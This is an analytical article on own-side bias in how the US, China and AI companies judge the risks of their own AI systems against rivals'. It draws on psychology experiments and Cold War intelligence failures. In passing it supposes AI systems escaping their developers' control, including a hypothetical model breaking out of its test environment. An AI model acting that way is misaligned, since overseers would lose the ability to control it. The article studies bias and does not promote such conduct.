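# Own-side bias in judging AI risk: how nations and AI companies rate their own systems against their rivals'

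## What own-side bias is and how it differs from justified distrust

Own-side bias in judging AI risk is the tendency to rate the AI systems of one's own country or company as safer than a rival's by more than the evidence supports. The bias is hard to study because distrust of a rival is often reasonable, and a biased judgement can sound the same as a reasonable one.

Two sets of remarks from 2026 show the pattern. In April the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company called such abilities "dangerous in the wrong hands" and invaluable for repairing software. It gave the model to selected partners for defensive work and wrote that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Leah Siskind, a researcher at the think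 tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, was blunter. She said in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that Anthropic was "making the responsible call" but that China would weaponize models of this level once it had them.

In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, described the same capability at a conference in Beijing. He likened Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon", as Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?*, and argued that a Chinese equivalent would give his country a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability". He also presented a tool he called China's version of Mythos. Siskind and Zhou were both talking about software that finds holes in other software, and each saw a responsible use at home and a weapon abroad.

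Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The US has tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips since 2022, arguing that the Chinese military would use them to strengthen itself with AI. The Cipher Brief (2026) cites estimates that open Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. It also cites a March 2026 US intelligence assessment that Beijing aims to take the lead by 2030.

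### Two kinds of risk

Someone who calls a rival's AI dangerous may mean either of two risks. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system does serious harm that its holder did not intend. It depends on the system and its safeguards, including how the lab trained it, what the tests found, and whether anyone can stop it. Hostile-use risk is the risk that the holder deliberately uses the system against others. It depends on the holder's aims and on who is judging, since a weapon that protects one country threatens another.

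The split follows a common one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions and counts loss of control among the malfunctions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives misuse, misalignment and structural risks as the usual categories. Malicious use is a wider term than misuse by the system's holder, because it also covers scammers and criminal groups. Loss of control usually has a narrower meaning than it does here, namely systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

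The two risks sometimes overlap. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that people may design or instruct a system to undermine human control. A government could also launch an autonomous cyberweapon at an enemy and then be unable to recall it.

For the most part, though, the two risks differ, and knowing which country holds an AI system offers the least reassurance about loss of control. A system that escapes its developers' control endangers the country that built it along with everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might push the US to race for superintelligence also imply that racing would raise the risk of losing control of it.

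### Measuring the bias

The size of the bias is the gap that a person sees between the two systems, minus the gap that the evidence supports:

bias = (judged rival risk − judged own risk) − (warranted rival risk − warranted own risk)

The second bracket is the warranted difference. Suppose an official puts the risk of serious harm at 20% for the rival's system and 5% for her own side's, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the evidence about the systems and their holders supports a gap of 5 points, her own-side bias is 10 points.

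The same 10 points can come from quite different mistakes, and large mistakes can leave no bias at all:

| Case | Judged rival | Judged own | Warranted rival | Warranted own | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates the rival's risk | 20% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10 points |
| Underrates her own side's risk | 20% | 5% | 20% | 15% | 10 points |
| Overrates both equally | 40% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 0 points |
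| Sees no gap where one exists | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

The second case is arguably the most worrying, because that official is right about the rival and keeps running a system three times as risky as she believes. The last case is a bias in the rival's favour, which can arise from mirror-imaging, where an analyst assumes that a rival thinks and decides as the analyst's own side would. Because the measure works in percentage points, it can understate bias when risks are very small. Someone could rate the rival's system ten times as dangerous without good reason and still show a bias of less than a point.

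### When each side accuses the other

Suppose American officials say their leading system is less likely to escape control than China's, and Chinese officials say the reverse. At least one side is wrong, but that doesn't mean either is biased. Each side knows its own safeguards well and barely knows the other's, so each might honestly reach its view from the evidence it has. That explanation becomes less plausible if both sides have seen the same test results and still disagree.

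Hostile use is different because it involves two separate harms, an American attack on China and a Chinese attack on the United States. If each has a 10% chance of happening, an American estimating the danger to Americans will say 10% for the Chinese system and close to zero for the American one. A Chinese official estimating the danger to China will say the reverse. Both are right, and neither is biased according to the formula.

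The fears about Mythos look much like this. *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Zhou warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could use such models to scan critical systems while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director at US Cyber Command, gave him some support when she told Nextgov that she saw "a huge potential" in the model for the government's offensive hackers. Zhou also said that such AI could bring offensive advantage as well as defence, which is roughly what Siskind expected of China.

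Even within one country, which AI someone trusts can depend on who they are and why they are using it. A graduate student quoted in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* used the Chinese model DeepSeek to keep her data away from the US government. When she wanted to complain about her university, she switched to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out. Her choices were consistent, since a different government could hurt her in each case.

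People outside both the US and China could face hostile use of AI by either government. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither country, asks whether anyone has justified the assumption that human-level AI would be better in the hands of the US government than of the Chinese Communist Party. For an outsider, "theirs is worse" is a claim about two comparable risks, and it can be plainly false.

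### Why a difference in judgement is not proof

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, say that bias is measured against an optimal model, a standard for what a person should have concluded. AI risk has no agreed standard of that kind. Nobody knows the warranted probability that a particular lab's system will escape control, so we usually can't measure how far someone's estimate is from it.

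An observer also cannot detect the bias from how people handle evidence. The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes this point about myside bias, the weighing of evidence in favour of one's own opinions or group, in *The Bias that Divides Us* (Quillette, 2020). He argues that it is rational to judge new evidence partly by what one already believes if the belief rests on knowledge. It becomes a problem when the belief is a conviction, something the person wants to be true. Two analysts may write identical memos doubting a Chinese lab's safety report. One doubts it because the lab's earlier reports proved false, and is using knowledge. The other, who would like Chinese labs to be careless, doubts it because the lab is Chinese, and is projecting a conviction.

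Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to tell such people apart. The order in which facts arrive should not affect the final beliefs of someone who updates rationally. The researchers gave participants real US ballot propositions and showed them party endorsements either before or after the reasons for and against. The order made no detectable difference to how much their own party's endorsement swayed them. In a second experiment, the researchers assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. People who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start.

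These experiments concern American ballot measures, so they apply to own-side bias about AI only by analogy. But the analogy may fit officials and company executives, because they argue for a side as part of their job.

A public statement may also not reflect what the speaker believes. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining AI risk has itself become a field of competition. She describes companies that pick safety benchmarks to suit their own methods and suggest that the real risks lie with competitors. Anthropic and 360 both sell the kind of tool they were calling important. Their statements show what each company found useful to say, but are weaker evidence of what anyone there believes.

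### The swap test

A swap test can measure bias even when the warranted difference between two real systems is unknown. The experimenter describes an AI system, its safeguards and its test results, and changes only whose system it is. Some participants read that it belongs to their own country, others that it belongs to a rival. If the description covers everything relevant to loss of control, the warranted difference in that risk is zero, and any gap between the two groups' risk ratings is bias.

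A good swap test has to say who checked the safeguards. Otherwise readers will fill the gap with what they know about each country, and some of that may be sound. The test also needs participants from both sides. If only Americans take part and they mark down the Chinese system, they may be favouring their own side, or they may hold a low opinion of Chinese companies that people in Brazil or Kenya would share. If Chinese participants mark down the American system on the same facts, an opinion that outsiders would share can't explain both groups' ratings.

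In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 American adults that a new chatbot was either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI", using otherwise matching descriptions. Everyone then held a three-round debate with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants who were told the chatbot was Chinese had less "human-like trust" in it, which concerns benevolence and integrity. The two groups did not differ reliably in "functionality trust", which concerns competence and usefulness, or in how much the chatbot changed their minds.

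This is a true swap of labels, but it measures trust and persuasion rather than risk, and all the participants were American. The results weakly suggest that people are more suspicious of the intentions behind a rival's AI than of how well it works.

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had used both domestic and foreign AI. Those who trusted Chinese institutions more also had more emotional trust in DeepSeek relative to ChatGPT. But the two products differ in many ways, and so do the governments that could obtain a user's data, so the survey cannot separate own-side bias from a justified difference in trust.

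The risk of hostile use depends partly on who holds the system, so a swap test that changes the holder also changes the warranted answer. Even in a perfect test, a gap between the two groups might therefore reflect bias or good sense about who has reason to attack whom.

### When distrust of a rival is warranted

A government can distrust a rival's AI for good reasons, and the American case against China rests mainly on secrecy, past conduct and weak accountability.

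Secrecy limits what anyone can check. A government can question its own country's engineers and ask to see failed tests, but for a rival's system it may have little more than the rival's word. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not made public, so the true gap in capability could be smaller or larger than it looks. This uncertainty justifies some extra caution where the worst outcomes are very bad, and a developer with alarming results has an obvious motive to keep quiet about them. American labs have that motive too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers in general have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

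Past conduct is the kind of knowledge Stanovich allows. Anthropic names China among the states behind cyberattacks that have threatened civilian infrastructure and military readiness. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. In September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a growing cyber danger. He did not address China's own use of AI in offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting.

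Accountability depends on who can refuse an order. According to The Cipher Brief, China's centralised system lets the state incorporate civilian AI companies into its military modernisation. Anthropic, by contrast, refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance for the Pentagon, and sued after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A company that can sue its own government is a check on hostile use, although the designation shows that a company can be penalised for refusing.

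A Chinese analyst could make a similar case against the United States. Anthropic's group of Mythos partners excluded China, US agencies are known to stockpile software exploits, and American courts would do little to reassure someone in Shanghai who fears an American cyberattack. Each case may be sound given its author's position.

Both cases are also mostly about hostile use. A record of cyberattacks is some evidence of a government's aims, but very little evidence of whether its labs can keep a model under control. Secrecy and weak oversight are relevant to control, but a critic has to show that they apply to the particular lab. Martin reports that, a day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published a new AI governance framework that names loss of control as a core risk. The framework is only guidance, but it is evidence against the idea that Chinese authorities ignore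 the problem.

Evidence about particular systems also goes out of date. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects such as Tibet or Falun Gong. When the AI company Cognition looked for the same behaviour in newer models, it found no statistically meaningful difference, according to the Taipei Times (2026). CrowdStrike's result was a good reason to distrust R1's code, but not to distrust every later Chinese model without new tests.

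## Why people judge their own group more leniently

Psychologists' knowledge of own-side bias comes almost entirely from experiments on subjects other than AI, such as cars and party politics. In most of them, people judged the same facts more kindly when their own side benefited. It is much less certain how far this applies to a government comparing two AI systems, and some of the experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear.

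### The car experiment

The closest thing to a swap test of a dangerous technology is an experiment about cars. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) told one group of Americans that a US Department of Transportation study had found a particular German car "8 times more likely than a typical family car" to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. They also told them that the department was considering recommending a ban on sales. Participants then answered, on a six-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", whether the United States should ban the sale of the car and whether it should be allowed on US streets like other cars.

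A second group read a version with the roles reversed, in which the American study had found the Ford Explorer eight times as deadly and the German transport department was considering banning it. The figure was real and referred to the Explorer.

| Participants who wanted to | German car in the US | American car in Germany | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% | 27.0 points |
| Keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% | 34.5 points |

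Most participants wanted the German car off American streets, and most would have let the American car onto German ones.

Stanovich, writing in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, attributed the gap to our tendency to judge a situation from our own perspective. That could mean participants were more lenient toward Ford because it is American, or that they cared more about American crash victims than German ones, which would produce the same gap even if they thought no better of Ford. The experiment changed the nationality of the car and the victims together, so its results fit either explanation. A version with both cars on American streets could separate them. The researchers also named the Explorer, a familiar model, but not the German car, and they asked about bans rather than how dangerous each car was.

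Even so, the car is a better analogy for loss-of-control risk than most of the research on rival nations, because the harm is accidental.

Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could notice the inconsistency. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, argue that this makes the test more lifelike, since people outside courtrooms are rarely told to set their opinions aside. An American official who reads about a failed safety test at a Chinese lab, for example, has no identical report about an American lab to compare it with.

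### Double standards for the same act

During the Cold War, Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, asked 320 college freshmen to rate 50 actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had recently taken. The students almost always rated the actions favourably when the United States had taken them, and usually rated the same actions unfavourably when the Soviet Union had.

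The double standard was most extreme for warlike and competitive actions, fairly small for conciliatory ones, and almost absent for the free sharing of information. If judgments of AI follow the same pattern, they should be most distorted about military models and the race for the lead, and least distorted about published safety research.

Part of the gap in how American students judged warlike acts may have been reasonable. A Soviet military move threatened them in a way that an American one did not. That would justify feeling more threatened by it, but it hardly justifies approving of the same act by their own government.

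*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) repeated the test with American and French-Canadian students. Both groups judged the United States more leniently than the Soviet Union, and the Americans did so more strongly. Loyalty to the United States can't easily explain the Canadians' answers. They may have sided with an ally, or known things about Soviet conduct that justified a lower rating. The Americans' extra leniency is therefore a better guide to own-side bias than the full gap between their ratings of the two countries.

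Not every experiment finds a double standard. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *We only care what you do, not who you are*, tested whether public support for a war against a government that violates human rights depends on whether that government is an ally, and found that the alliance made almost no difference. An ally is not one's own country, but the result suggests that people don't always judge an act only by who commits it.

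### Circumstances at home, character abroad

People also explain the same behaviour differently depending on who did it. Suppose a lab publishes its safety results three months late. Officials in its own country might say the staff were overworked, while officials in a rival country might suspect the lab was hiding something.

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) describes an experiment that showed people making excuses for a bad result. Twenty pairs of Stanford students took a bogus test of "social intelligence". The experimenter then told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well, and told the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid. Leaving out the other five pairs, the successful students rated its validity at 4.53 out of 7 on average and the unsuccessful ones at 2.13. The students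 were protecting their own self-esteem, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how citizens defend their country.

People also read hostility into what a rival does. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) used two surveys of American Republicans and Democrats to study how feeling threatened relates to the way people explain each party's motives in their conflict. People who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively, but they did not rate their own party any differently.

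If the same holds between countries, a government that feels threatened will err mainly by overrating the risk from its rival's AI, and reassurance about its own labs will not correct that. But these were surveys, so they can't show whether feeling threatened causes the harsher ratings or results from them.

A rival's motives can also look worse than they are because the rival does too little to explain them. Econlib (2015) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who argue that leaders who mean no harm assume that others know this. They therefore make too little effort to reassure the other side, which perceives more hostility than exists and responds with hostility of its own.

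*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024), a survey experiment on the Chinese and American publics, found evidence consistent with this pattern in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. In a monograph on US competition with China, Abbe (2026) writes that American observers are prone to egocentric bias and Chinese observers to adversarial perceptions. So even if both governments are biased, their biases may differ in kind and size.

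### Discounting what a rival proposes

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because a rival made it. Some suspicion is sensible, since negotiators seldom propose things that would hurt their own side, and it is an error only when it goes further than that reason justifies.

In 2003 the psychologist Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy and told them that either most Democrats or most Republicans in Congress strongly supported it. Both groups liked the policy better when told their own party supported it. The correlation between party backing and approval was about 0.70, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). The experiment was small, with 79 students, and did not involve negotiation.

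This bias could easily affect negotiations over an AI agreement. If China proposed that each country's inspectors test the other's models, American officials would have good reason to worry about spying. They might also reject terms they would have accepted from Britain, and negotiators could find it very hard to tell whether an objection came from the risk of spying or from bias against China.

### How large the effect is

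*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 51 experimental results from 18,815 people. Cohen's result was the largest. All the experiments gave Americans closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. Some varied who backed a policy, as Cohen did, while others varied a study's results and kept its methods the same.

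The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.208 to 0.280. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.245 means the groups' average ratings differ by about half a standard deviation. Roughly 69% of the people who saw the welcome version would rate it above the average for the unwelcome one, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Ditto and colleagues call the effect modest, but it is large enough to tip a close decision.

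The effect varies widely around this average. The researchers estimate that the true effect in a given setting could lie anywhere from practically zero to about 0.49. Unpublished studies averaged 0.139, compared with 0.266 for published ones. This may mean that journals favour striking results, although two further checks found no sign of this.

Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, at 0.235 and 0.255. This is a reason to doubt either side of a rivalry when it says that only the other side is biased. It is not evidence that the US and China are equally biased about AI, because every participant was American and the rival groups were parties in the same country.

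### Whether different starting beliefs explain it

A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that they show bias, because people on different sides start with different beliefs, which can make it rational for them to read the same evidence differently.

Suppose two officials read a report that a lab's AI model broke out of its test environment. Testers make mistakes, so such a report appears 80% of the time when a lab is careless and 20% of the time when it is careful. If an official starts with probability *p* that the lab is careless, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives her new probability:

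P(careless | report) = 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))

The first official works in the lab's own country, has inspected it often, and starts at 10%. The second works abroad, has heard bad things about it, and starts at 60%. After reading the report, the first is at 31% and thinks the lab is probably careful and the report a false alarm. The second is at 86% and thinks the report is probably right. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but to an observer they look just like two people with myside bias.

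Stanovich accepts this reasoning for knowledge but not for convictions, where he recommends starting from 50%. The philosopher Neil Levy disagrees. In a review of Stanovich's book, reprinted in The Wright Initiative's *Only My Opinion Counts*, he argues that non-experts often do better to adopt the views of leaders who share their values, because those leaders probably hear from experts. By this argument, an American who believes US officials about Chinese AI might be reasoning well.

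Levy makes a reasonable case that ordinary citizens can be rational in deferring to their own government, but the case is much weaker for officials, since they are the people everyone else defers to. He also grants that rational beliefs can be false, so a citizen who sensibly defers to her own government may still be wrong about a rival's labs.

Experimenters can rarely rule out the sceptic's explanation that participants are drawing on prior knowledge, but they can make it less plausible. Ditto and colleagues recommend matching the two versions of the information in every respect except which side they favour, and asking participants about its quality rather than whether they accept its conclusion. Oskamp's studies do poorly by those standards, because a student who disapproved of a Soviet act might have been drawing on everything else she knew about the Soviet Union. Cohen's study is open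 to the same objection, since a party's endorsement is some evidence of what a policy is likely to do.

A 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper meets both conditions. They asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to rate the methods of studies on whether it deters murder. Participants rated the same methods more highly when the results supported their own view. But a surprising result is sometimes a fair reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a study, so even with this design, a sceptic could argue that the ratings were reasonable.

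Experimenters can better rule out the effect of differing prior beliefs by assigning people to sides. Little and Nunnari did this in their ballot experiment. The assigned side had more influence on people who knew it before reading the facts, and earlier beliefs can't explain that difference. Researchers can't assign officials a nationality, but they could vary when officials learn whose AI system they are reading about. If learning this first changes the final judgement, differing prior beliefs are not the whole explanation.

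### The bias blind spot

People who know about these biases tend to think they affect others more than themselves. Pronin and colleagues described eight of them, including reactive devaluation, to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly each bias affected them and the average American. On a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. They also rated their own parents as less biased than the average American, so people may make a similar exception for those close to them. The results were similar when other students compared themselves with classmates, and in a survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport.

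Learning about a bias right after showing it didn't help most students recognize it in themselves. Of 91 students who compared themselves with their peers on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that most people do this, but only 24% of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too flattering. Most of the rest called their ratings accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

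In the experiment with the bogus test, the students also judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. In the 15 pairs that showed the bias, they noticed it in their partner but underestimated it in themselves, rating the influence at 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

One explanation is that people look inward for signs of bias and find none, because the bias works without their noticing. Consistent with this, Pronin and colleagues found no such gap for procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people can easily notice in themselves. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) reports strong evidence of the effect from two experiments with 1,057 people. But the best-supported explanation was that the effect comes largely from how people interpret the experimenters' questions, not from a true failure of self-knowledge.

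Political groups also accuse each other of bias. Ditto and colleagues asked 951 website visitors how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Each party's supporters thought it described the other party much better. An American and a Chinese negotiator could likewise call each other's risk estimates biased, and both might be right.

### Whether intelligence or expertise protects against it

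Higher intelligence does little to reduce this bias. In the car experiment, people above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it. Stanovich, West and Toplak also describe a comparison of stronger and weaker students on 15 policy questions that had produced myside bias, in which the stronger students were not less biased on any question.

More intelligent people are better at putting their beliefs aside when a task tells them to. For instance, the instructions might ask participants to assume that everything people smoke is healthy, and then to judge whether a conclusion about cigarettes follows. Without such instructions, more intelligent people seem no more likely than anyone else to notice that they should put their beliefs aside.

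Education may reduce myside bias a little. The Wright Initiative describes a study of 112 undergraduates in which the bias fell with each year at university, even after the researchers controlled for age and ability. But in a broader summary in Quillette, Stanovich reports no correlation with education. He also reports that more capable people had larger blind spots. They correctly believe they are less prone to most biases, but wrongly assume this is true of myside bias too.

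*The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) reports that the bias depends more on the topic than on the person, and that even expert reasoners show it. An analyst who is scrupulously fair about tax policy may be biased about China, so a reputation for good judgement in one field is poor evidence of impartiality in another.

There is little direct evidence on officials. The experiments that Ditto and colleagues pooled include one with 30 US mayors, which found a correlation of 0.389, and one with 88 bureaucrats, which found 0.199. Only the result for mayors was statistically significant, and both samples are too small to show whether officials are more or less biased than the public. Kertzer has better evidence that elites are not fundamentally different from the public. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), he compared 162 pairs of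 experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

None of these experiments tested AI specialists. Specialists know more than mayors about how models escape control and should estimate the risk better, but there is little reason to expect them to apply that knowledge evenly to their own lab and a rival's.

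### From individuals to organisations

Governments and companies judge AI through committees and chains of review. Averaging many people's opinions cancels out individual errors when those errors are random, but if everyone favours the same side, averaging doesn't remove that bias.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments to test whether group discussion reduces tendencies that make conflict more likely, such as reactive devaluation. Groups were as susceptible as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than similar-minded ones. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer said that "in some contexts, groups seem to make worse decisions". In another of his group experiments, *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), groups began with higher estimates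 of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived.

These results suggest that working as a committee does not by itself protect people from bias. But small experimental groups differ greatly from intelligence agencies and frontier labs, where staff have months to work, access to secret or proprietary data, and careers that depend on the answer. We therefore can't use Ditto's average of 0.245 to work out how far such an organisation's risk estimate is off. The organisation's procedures might reduce or increase the bias, and its leaders might publish a figure that few of the staff believe.

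The advisers a leader consults also matter. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Kertzer and three other researchers analysed 2,685 discussions of foreign policy that American presidents held with their advisers during the Cold War, up to 1988. They found that confrontational choices became more likely as hawks dominated the debate, even after accounting for the president's own leanings. Two governments with equally biased citizens could therefore reach quite different judgements of a rival's AI, depending on whom their leaders consult.

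## How intelligence agencies misjudge rivals

Intelligence agencies are professionals at judging rivals, with secret data and months to work, yet they have still made large mistakes, both overestimating and underestimating them. The United States provides the best record of these judgments because it has declassified many of its Cold War estimates of Soviet forces, which historians can compare with what the Soviet Union actually built.

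That record shows how far an agency misjudged the rival, which is half of the comparison needed to measure own-side bias. The other half is an equally careful estimate of the agency's own country, and intelligence agencies rarely make one.

### Mirror-imaging

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, he defines mirror-imaging as "filling gaps in the analyst's own knowledge" by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances.

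The error starts when an analyst doesn't know how a foreign government sees its own interests and fills the gap by asking what she would do in its place. Because the answer seems sensible to her, she stops treating it as a guess and forecasts with more confidence than her evidence supports. Heuer grants that analysts who can't learn how a foreign leader thinks may have nothing else to go on, but he advises them never to put much confidence in the result.

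In 1977, US agencies saw what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. Officials who knew least about the country were especially likely to reason this way.

Knowing a country well only partly protects analysts from mirror-imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders think as they do. Jack Davis, who worked at the CIA for half a century, discusses this in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). He writes that experts resent the charge of mirror-imaging because they have spent years learning how particular leaders think, but that they still fill gaps in their knowledge with what would make sense to an American. In October 1973, CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilising but judged war with Israel unlikely, reasoning that shrewd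 rulers would not start a war they were bound to lose. Their assessment went to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger hours after he had learned that the war had begun.

Mirror-imaging can make a rival look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the analyst's own side does. If her country's AI labs hold back models that fail safety tests, she may assume the rival's labs do too. If her country's labs are racing, she may assume the rival is too.

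### India's nuclear tests

On 11 May 1998, India began a series of nuclear tests that US intelligence had not predicted. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party had taken office in March after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for the US Congress.

The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah told reporters that intelligence and policy officials had an "everybody-thinks-like-us" mindset and had expected the BJP to behave as Americans would. They assumed that politicians drop some of their campaign promises once they discover how hard governing is. They also couldn't see why a government would give up economic benefits by testing. Where they lacked knowledge of the BJP, they assumed it would act like Western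 politicians, and they reported no sign of a test in the near term.

Mirror-imaging and India's efforts to conceal its plans both contributed to the surprise. Indian leaders had assured American officials that they planned nothing hasty. Meanwhile, crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking spot by dawn, and scientists travelled under false identities (Clark 2021). India may have learned what to hide in late 1995, when the United States detected an earlier set of preparations and protested. When a reporter asked how much of the surprise was due to an intelligence failure and how much to Indian secrecy, Jeremiah answered "about equal".

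India was not an American rival either. Best reports that some observers suspected US intelligence officers of favouring India. The tests are therefore evidence of mirror-imaging, but not of how analysts judge a country they distrust.

### Mirror-image perception and worst-case estimation

Mirror-image perception is nearly the reverse of mirror-imaging, in which an analyst believes that a rival resembles her own side. In mirror-image perception, each side believes that the rival is its opposite, and only an outsider is likely to notice how similar the two beliefs are. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, travelled around the Soviet Union in 1960 talking to ordinary people. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that they described the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union, as an aggressor whose government deceived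 its own people and could not be trusted.

Bronfenbrenner relied on conversations rather than a controlled survey, but the two sides' intelligence services showed a similar pattern. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that Soviet, American and NATO estimates always assumed the other side would start a war. Some of this was ordinary planning, since a country that doesn't intend to attack needs to prepare only for an enemy's attack. But he also finds signs that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated how warlike the West was.

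Worst-case estimation means reporting the most dangerous plausible threat instead of the most likely one. According to Garthoff, American analysts thought this was prudent because underestimating the Soviet Union could bring defeat, whereas overestimating it would only be like buying too much insurance. Worst-case estimation can be a sound basis for planning. It produces own-side bias when officials mistake the worst case for a best estimate, or when they judge the rival by the worst case and their own side by the most likely one.

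Besides costing money, arming against an exaggerated threat may lead the other country to arm in response. Garthoff found that American estimates almost never allowed for this, and instead treated Soviet plans as fixed whatever the United States did.

A single estimate can combine mirror-imaging with a worst-case assumption. The analyst assumes that the rival values the same weapon her own side does, but would use it for conquest, while her own side wants it for defence. For example, an American might assume that Chinese leaders want superintelligence as much as American labs do and would use it to dominate everyone else. Both assumptions could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

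### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was opening up a "bomber gap", and from 1957 they feared a "missile gap". Neither existed. Garthoff gives the estimates and the numbers that the Soviet Union actually fielded:

| Soviet weapon | Year of estimate | US estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 1955–57 | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
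| Refuelling tankers | 1954 | 850 by 1959 | Never more than about 70 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| Intercontinental missiles (US Air Force view) | 1961 | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| Medium bombers | 1954–57 | About 700 by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missiles | 1960 | 250 launchers, then no growth | 709 in 1964 |
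| Intercontinental missiles | 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

Until 1961 the agencies overestimated the weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those meant for targets in Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes much of this to mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about the intercontinental balance and called the regions around the Soviet border "peripheral", but those regions were not peripheral to Soviet planners, who had NATO's nuclear forces nearby. Analysts made the same mistake in the tanker estimate when they assumed that the Soviets shared the American focus on intercontinental attack and would want to refuel their bombers to reach the United States.

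Worst-case assumptions made the missile estimates less accurate. Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, says the CIA and its partners had almost no hard information. He thinks they relied mainly on American experts' opinions of how many missiles a country could build after a successful test. But the Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile, as satellite photographs showed in 1961.

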